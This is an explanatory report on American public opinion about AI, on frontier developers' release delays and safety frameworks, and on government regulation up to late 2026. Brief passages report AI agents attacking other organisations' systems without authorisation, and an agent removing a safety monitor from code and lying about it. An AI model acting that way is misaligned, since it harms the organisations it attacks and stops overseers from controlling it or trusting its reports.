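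How much worry a poll finds also depends on its wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data. He used only surveys that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for can give absurd results. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, while Pew found 3 per cent. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the gap varied. Pew offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", and 37 per cent chose it.

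In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 per cent of respondents said they were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35 per cent said they were somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73 per cent of Americans believe there is a risk. That is true in a weak sense, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely. In an October poll of 2,545 adults, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 per cent called the risk of human extinction high.

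Polls also ask about slowing AI down in different ways. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and 47 per cent chose slowing down while 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. An online poll of 2,064 adults for Politico, reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), found that 48 per cent supported a pause and 31 per cent supported carrying on as before. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Together, the polls show that most people would accept a slowdown, but support for a complete stop depends on its length and what would end it.

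Support is strongest for rules that most people would hardly notice. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were opposed. Companies would feel such a slowdown first.

The public's worries also differ somewhat from the dangers the incidents exposed. In the same poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm by themselves. The poll came two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another company on their own initiative.

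### From worry to rules, votes and habits

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed seven countries and found more support for regulation among people who thought AI was risky and among those who knew more about it. Trust in technology firms, trust in government and political ideology made no clear difference. But people who already favour regulation may be quicker to see risks, so the survey can't show that a new warning would change anyone's mind.

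Information alone may not be enough to increase support for regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of European attitudes, found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it knew more about European Union rules, but this did not directly make them more likely to support legal requirements. Their view of whether the existing rules went far enough mattered more. An accident might therefore increase support mainly by showing that current rules had failed. The study did not test this by giving some people an account of an AI accident and comparing their answers with other people's.

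Worried people also need someone they trust to act on their concerns. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23 per cent preferred the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, from December 2025, found voters almost evenly divided over whether the technology industry, the states or Congress should oversee AI. A truck driver who expected AI to take his job told AP-NORC's reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

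In the November 2026 US midterm elections, more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Candidates who promise to limit AI can now expect some reward from voters, even though AI investors and executives spent tens of millions of dollars to elect friendlier ones. But the poll combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for other reasons, such as electricity bills. Voters also say that many issues matter to them, and the Democrats would probably have gained seats anyway, because the party out of the White House usually does in midterms.

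Americans are using AI more even as more of them worry about it. Between April and November 2025, the share who used AI every day at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In the Fox News poll, 48 per cent of voters used AI at least monthly, up 6 points in half a year, while 63 per cent were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points in two years. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four adults used chatbots every day by early 2026.

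In the October poll of 2,545 adults, 57 per cent said that AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said that it was good for them personally. Someone who thinks both can reasonably keep using it, because refusing alone would mean giving up a useful tool with almost no effect on society. They might still vote for a rule that applied to everyone. But companies can see use rising long before any such rule exists, which gives them a reason to keep going.

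Heavy use of AI may soften people's opposition to it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 46 per cent of non-users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 34 per cent of heavy users. The gap may only mean that people who dislike AI avoid it. Even among heavy users, just 23 per cent expected a positive effect, and 65 per cent of all respondents said that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

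## Whether AI developers hold back when it costs them

AI companies have held models back several times since 2019, each time for a week to nine months. A delay is stronger evidence of restraint if the company gave up something valuable, if outsiders could check that it did, and if its rivals did not hold back too. The best-known cases all come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Case | What the company held back | For how long | What it gave up | What outsiders could check | What rivals did meanwhile |
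|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | The larger versions | Nine months | Almost no income | Which versions were public | Two students published a copy |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025) | The release | Almost a week | A few days in a close race, during a funding round | Nothing at the time | xAI released Grok 3 |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic, 2026) | Sale to the general public | About four months | Part of a lead of several months, Amodei says | Who could get access | Narrowed the lead |
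| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | The release | OpenAI dropped this version | A launch just before its developer conference | That no launch took place | Google released new models within weeks |
| The next Claude model (Anthropic, 2026) | The first stage of training | At least six weeks | Some progress on its next model | A statement in the share prospectus | Google and Moonshot AI released new models |

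### GPT-2 and a cheap copy

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

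The delay cost OpenAI almost nothing, because the company had no product to sell at the time. It also didn't stop others from replicating the full model. In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This supports the view that somebody else will build what a careful developer withholds, at least when the method is public and the price is low, though students could not afford to copy a frontier model today.

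OpenAI also did not publish the files of its next model, GPT-3, in 2020. By then it was selling access to the model, and publishing the files would have let others use it without paying OpenAI. Since then, a company's refusal to publish its models has been weak evidence of caution.

The technology blog Tech Trenches treats GPT-2 as the start of a pattern in which AI companies call their products dangerous and ask for regulation. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, and the blog notes that his warnings in 2026 fell close to product launches and to Anthropic's stock market listing. It admits it can't prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic released new models in September, October and November, so almost any date that autumn was close to a launch.

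### A week in February 2025

Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet after its safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons, according to the news site Infobae, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. The model was about to go on sale, competitors were rushing out their own, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

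Anthropic's safety framework at the time sorted models into levels. A model at level 2 might give some instructions for making a biological weapon, but they would be no more reliable or detailed than what a web search could find. A model at level 3 would substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. If a model reached level 3, Anthropic had to protect it better against theft and block dangerous answers. If it couldn't do that immediately, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

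Amodei called the delay "painful". It was a real decision under pressure, but the test results favoured the company, so nobody knows how long he would have waited otherwise. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its next large model, Claude Opus 4, had reached level 3. It released the model with the stricter safeguards its framework required, which let the company keep selling.

### Mythos and the division of the market

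Claude Mythos is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished product that many customers wanted. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding software flaws. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. Tech Trenches dates this from February to June, so about half the delay had passed before the public knew the model existed. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

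That is his own estimate, and outsiders cannot confirm it. The restriction also had some benefits. The selected organisations could still use the model, the announcement advertised its capabilities, and the developer could still deploy it internally. But competitors had four months to catch up, so the cost was probably considerable.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a strongly partisan account, a group on the chat service Discord got into the restricted model on the day of the announcement. A company that limits who can use a model therefore also has to secure every route into it.

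On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. The company has kept the two-part arrangement since then, and in November it released Fable 5.2 to the general public and Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. Restricted release has lasted longer than the other forms of restraint, probably because it still lets a company sell to both groups.

### Halts in the late summer and autumn of 2026

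Anthropic paused some of its training after its models broke into other organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers who normally trained new models worked on safeguards instead, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work.

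Ending a pause based on results is better than choosing a date in advance, but Anthropic both set the criteria and judged whether its teams had met them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes at the companies were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol minutes later.

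OpenAI then halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the successor to GPT-6 Astra had done worse in safety tests and that OpenAI made the decision on the eve of its developer conference.

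Dropping the upgrade is one of the better examples of restraint, because the model was ready, an audience was waiting and no public accident had forced the decision. But it did nothing about the faults of GPT-6 Astra, which customers could still use. In October OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on that model had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

### Anthropic's steps of November 2026

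In a 30 November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from huge amounts of data. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters for detecting misuse improve. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that it pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model as well.

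Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The company can use the model for safety research immediately. Amodei calls this an experiment, and he wants a law that would make every leading company wait much longer.

Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees, including some senior team leaders, from the teams that advance its models to safety and security work, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already moved dozens of others. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

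The pause in general releases may be the most expensive of these measures, because a developer earns nothing from the public on a finished model until its release. Freedom Bunker reported that, according to people familiar with internal debates, both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei describing the company's setbacks in launching models as "costly delays".

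The pretraining delay is probably a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than it first appears. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, cites a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic also kept selling Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which had come out only three weeks earlier. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told CNBC.

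Rivals kept releasing models in the same weeks. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. On 4 November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. These releases preceded Amodei's essay, so they were not replies to it, but they show that a competitor has to change little when one company waits.

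### Whether anyone can see the delay

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins, so Tech Trenches argues that no outsider can audit the delay, and that it ends whenever Anthropic decides it is satisfied. In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter suspected "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, somebody inside would expose a fake delay.

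Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus. In the version filed on 26 October, it listed among the risks to investors that it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its models better against theft. The critics have a point that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. But the prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real, because a company that misleads investors there faces legal penalties. Tech Trenches accepts this and believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

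The prospectus also makes the motive less clear. A stolen model could help criminals or hostile states, but it would also give competitors the company's most valuable asset, so a delay to prevent theft is partly meant to protect the business.

The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because Anthropic draws the line between safety research and research that makes models more capable. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei writes in his essay that an evaluator could judge that line, but he doesn't commit anyone to checking whether the company observes the wait. Outside evaluators do work inside Anthropic, but Zvi thinks the companies have not given them the full access they were promised, since even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

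### How much time the measures gain

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. If METR's trend held, six weeks later a rival's models would handle tasks about 30 per cent longer than before, which is a noticeable loss for a company with only a slight lead.

The delay to pretraining does little to protect everyone else. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. A six-week delay can shrink to a few days because other research continues. Researchers keep finding better methods and testing them on smaller models, so the company should be able to train a better model in January than it could have in November.

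The 14-day wait does more if Anthropic keeps to it for every new model, because the delays add up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model to extend the estimate to superintelligence (ASI).

| Wait before a new model can help build the next | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
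|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 months later | 126 days later |
| 90 days | About 2 months later | About 5 months later | No estimate |

Lifland gives single ranges for a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the split between the last two rows is approximate. All the figures have wide margins.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop the car. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 84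 days, but Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse.

Even these small gains would mostly disappear if OpenAI or Google were about as close to such abilities as Anthropic and did not also wait. Lifland still welcomes the 14 days, partly because a company that tries the method now will know how to use it later.

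### The rise in the shares

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches infers that investors didn't see the six-week delay as costly. If so, the delay was not much of a sacrifice for shareholders, but the share price isn't enough to establish that.

The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that same day, which forced funds that track them to buy the shares. The price was also already recovering. It had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, but was back to $91.88 by the last close before the essay (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Investors had known about the delay since October, so the offer price may already have reflected any cost. Some buyers may also have taken Amodei's warnings to mean that the company had something very powerful to sell.

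### Why organisations abandon AI projects

Frontier developers are a few unusual companies, and most AI systems that organisations abandon never make the news. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems. They reviewed about 160 academic papers, news reports and other sources, and sorted the reasons they found into six groups. They then searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that organisations had given up for good. Finally, they surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems, who described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and 5 that they thought should have ended but did not.

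| Reason to abandon the system | Cases in the public database (of 91) | Cases from the survey (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Complaints or advice from people outside the project team | 45 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Technical problems in development | 23 | 14 |
| Priorities and politics within the organisation | 10 | 9 |
| Too little money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

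Some of the database counts differ by a few cases elsewhere in the paper, but the contrast between the columns is far larger. Much of the contrast comes from how the cases were found. The database collects harms and scandals, and organisations had already deployed 85 per cent of the abandoned systems it lists. The survey includes projects that were dropped without publicity. In the three survey cases where ethical concerns played a part, respondents also gave at least two other kinds of reason, so nobody reported a project that ended on ethical grounds alone. The survey is small, and Chappidi and Singh recruited people through their professional networks, so the proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

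An organisation's stated reasons for withdrawing a system can mislead in either direction. Stanford researchers withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics said spread misinformation, but the university's spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of running it. Many withdrawn systems also came back. Chappidi and Singh excluded a number of cases because the organisation had only moved the system, changed a feature or waited. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued in Pittsburgh.

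The projects in the survey most often ended because of technical failure or lack of resources. These problems do little to constrain the leading AI companies, whose models work and whose investors give them enormous sums. One organisation in the survey gave up trying to build its own large language model to compete with the industry, partly because it lacked computing power and data. Measures that make training more expensive might therefore stop more projects than appeals to conscience would, though mostly at smaller developers.

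### Safety frameworks and careless rivals

The leading companies wrote their safety frameworks partly so that a decision to hold back would not depend on one person's judgment under time pressure. Once a threshold is reached, the company must have safeguards in place before it goes ahead. But all three of the best-known frameworks now make some promises depend on what rivals do.

| Company | What it may do if a rival goes ahead with weaker safeguards | A notable revision |
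|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stop delaying once it no longer has a significant lead | In February 2026 it dropped its unconditional pledge to stop |
| OpenAI | Lower its own requirements, after confirming that the risk has changed and saying so publicly | In April 2025 it reduced its risk levels to two and added this option |
| Google | Decide whether to adopt some safeguards according to whether others adopt them | In September 2025 it extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments |

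From October 2024, Anthropic's framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without them, on the grounds that its own model would then add little risk. It would then have to admit how dangerous AI in general had become and press the American government to act. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under level 3, Anthropic also stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand theft by the most sophisticated insiders. The company may have been right that no AI developer could yet stop such people, but it changed the requirement just before it would have applied.

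The 2026 version replaced the pledge to stop with a conditional promise to delay. If Anthropic is well ahead and the danger is serious, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it can contain the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. This fits the logic of a trust game, but it also makes the promise weakest in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying a model with High capability, which could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier. A model with Critical capability, which could open up new ways of causing such harm, also needs safeguards during development. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its requirements, but it says it will stay more protective than that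 company and won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The update also removed the danger of mass persuasion from the framework, leaving it to OpenAI's other policies.

Each of these clauses is reasonable taken alone, because a careful company that withholds a dangerous ability protects hardly anyone if that ability is already on sale. But the clauses allow companies to relax when a rival is careless without requiring them to become stricter when a rival is careful. If all the companies used their clauses, the least careful developer could set the standard for the rest.

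In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley uses hypothetical numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop on its own. If there were an 80 per cent chance of things going well with Anthropic developing powerful AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance with somebody else doing so, stopping would make a good outcome less likely. The argument depends on the 20-point difference and on the rival going just as fast without competition from Anthropic.

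Amodei makes one promise that doesn't depend on rivals. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Zvi says Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out, or why it would then stop. No outsider could tell when the condition had been met, because it is a belief held by the company's own leaders.

### Pressure from inside

Employees have had the most visible effect when they objected to a particular model, as when Anthropic's safety staff warned about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's researchers about GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases they could point to a specific danger in a product about to launch, and the company could respond just by changing the launch date.

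The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" made a broader request, addressed to the American government instead of the signatories' employers. Anthropic wrote afterwards that some of its senior leaders had signed along with many of its employees, and that it would soon explain how it planned to contribute. Amodei published his call for a slower pace within two weeks of that statement. The letter may have encouraged him, but he was already under pressure from the summer's incidents. Axios observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had settled on "the more anodyne term" pacing, and that neither was stopping.

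Skilled researchers have some power over their employers because they are hard to replace and rivals would hire them. That power works best against a company that is visibly less cautious than its competitors. When all the leading companies are moving at about the same speed, a researcher who resigns in protest has no slower rival to join. Many employees also receive part of their pay in shares, so a long delay in rollout could cost them money.

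### Proposals for shared limits

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. OpenAI instead held that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By November, OpenAI was proposing limits that the companies could agree on among themselves.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a limit to AI development and promise not to exceed it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a replacement for the current monitoring method, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Altman backed the idea, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric*.

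A shared ceiling needs a shared measure, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a test text has N tokens (words or pieces of words), and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and the perplexity is e^L. A lower loss means better predictions. The typical probability that the model gave to the correct token is e^(−L), which makes OpenAI's published figures easier to interpret, assuming that they use natural logarithms, as is usual.

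| Loss on OpenAI's test data | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities that nobody can yet name |

The last row is an extrapolation, and Pachocki did not propose it as the ceiling. The test data come from OpenAI's own code, so another company can't compare its scores directly. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists other weaknesses that OpenAI admits. For example, a model that reasons at length before answering can do much more without any change in its perplexity.

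That weakness could have made the scheme ineffective in recent years. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training, so a ceiling set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of it. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements for this reason. An evaluator at METR, speaking personally, still thought perplexity was a better basis for a ceiling than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration has come from using computing power more efficiently.

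Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Such openness could help rivals trust each other, although in Armstrong and colleagues' model, companies that learn how close they are take more risks.

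Eight days later, on the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, according to Tech Trenches. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and they asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. The statement included no numerical threshold, timetable or body to enforce the commitment. Pachocki's proposal came closer to a workable limit, but it left the industry to agree on the number, and the first reports named no other developer that had accepted the proposal. Each company would also measure itself using data that its rivals can't see.

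## Whether governments limit AI and keep the limits

OpenAI's proposal for a shared ceiling would have companies agree on a limit and measure their own compliance. A government could set the limit itself and fine companies that exceed it, but none has done so. Governments fairly often ban particular uses of AI and sometimes stop a product already on sale. They rarely interfere with the release of a new model, and almost never with training.

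| What governments restrain | Examples |
|---|---|
| A use | EU bans on social scoring and on sexual images of real people made without consent |
| A product on sale | Orders against ChatGPT in Italy and Cruise robotaxis in California, both in 2023 |
| A release | Compulsory security reviews of public chatbots in China, voluntary reviews in the United States |
| Training | Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, but no need for permission |

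### Banned uses

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has banned eight practices since February 2025. They include scoring people on their social behaviour, scraping photographs from the internet to build face databases, and reading employees' emotions at work. Few companies sold any of these in Europe, so few had a reason to fight the bans. But European governments wanted the police to have live face recognition in public places, and the final text lets officers use it to look for missing people and suspects in serious crimes.

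In January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it for a few weeks. European lawmakers then added a ban on such systems to the Digital Omnibus, a bill meant mainly to loosen the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A company that breaks the ban can be liable for €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

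The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep apps that make such images off their services. Going through these companies is probably the most practical way to enforce the ban, since many of the apps' makers have no office in Europe. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered one such app, Clothoff, to stop handling Italians' data, but its operator was based in the British Virgin Islands. General image generators are a harder case than apps built to make nudes, and the Commission is taking comments until January on how the ban applies.

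The US Congress has also acted against this harm, although it has passed no law on frontier models. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The House passed it 409 to 2.

Bans on using AI can fail when the government is the user. New Orleans banned police face recognition in 2020 and allowed it again in 2022, as violent crime rose. Virginia sharply restricted its local police's use of the technology in 2021 and relaxed the rule a year later. San Francisco kept its ban, but some of the city's officers asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

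### Products already on sale

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data on 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on so much personal data, did not check users' ages, and had let some users see parts of other people's conversations. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for opting out of having one's data used in training. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company contested the fine.

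On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California's motor vehicle agency suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

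Neither regulator needed a new law about AI, so each could act within weeks. The Italian authority used general data protection rules, and the California agency withdrew a permit that Cruise needed to drive. But each order stopped only one company, and use of the technology continued. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded, and Italians went back to a chatbot that worked much as before.

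### Duties that the EU postponed

The AI Act's longest list of duties covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding who gets a university place. Developers of these systems must assess risks, check their data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus delayed them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

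European industry had asked for a longer delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, urged the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. Sweden's prime minister had already called for a pause, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, later asked for a pause on the high-risk rules. They worried that Europe would fall further behind the United States and China. The Trump administration was also attacking European technology rules as unfair to American companies.

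The strongest reasons for delay were that the European standards bodies had missed their deadline for writing the technical standards companies would use to comply, and that several governments had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. More than 120 civil society groups still opposed the Omnibus, calling it a historic retreat on digital rights.

Some delay was reasonable, because companies can't easily follow a standard that nobody has written. But the people with the most to lose from the delay had little chance to resist it. Employers know what compliance will cost them, while rejected job applicants rarely find out that an AI system played a part. The duties also had not taken effect, so no regulator had enforcement staff to defend them, and no company had already paid to comply.

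### Releases

China comes closest to requiring permission for a release. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessment mainly checks for politically forbidden and other illegal content. Companies can train models and deploy them internally without it, because it applies only to AI offered to the public in China.

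The EU doesn't approve models in advance, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told European regulators about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but the paper expresses doubt that the Act reliably requires such reports.

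In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, the White House was weighing an order requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. The order Trump signed a few weeks later made the reviews voluntary, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call.

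The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September asks each company to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee follow up on problems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it has no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use.

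### What American states require

Two state legislatures tried to limit the release of AI models but ended up with disclosure rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in dangerous settings.

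The bill's author, Scott Wiener, returned in 2025 with SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but companies still decide what to release. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that year with a ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk, then agreed to drop the ban to get Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. Illinois adopted a similar disclosure law in 2026.

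Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic supported all three laws. He defended disclosure as the right policy while the dangers were unclear, because rules written too early might have missed the real dangers. Disclosure rules also burden a careful company less than other kinds of rules do.

### Attempts to override the states

Even these light rules met strong resistance from the White House and much of the technology industry, which want one national standard.

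| Date | Attempt to limit state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year freeze in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order creating a task force to sue states and threatening some broadband funds | No court had endorsed it by late November 2026 |
| February 2026 | A White House letter against a safety bill in Utah | The bill died in the state Senate |
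| June 2026 | A House draft with a three-year freeze on state rules about developing AI | Its sponsors split the draft into separate bills |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission proposal that federal policy already overrides some state laws | Still a proposal in late November |

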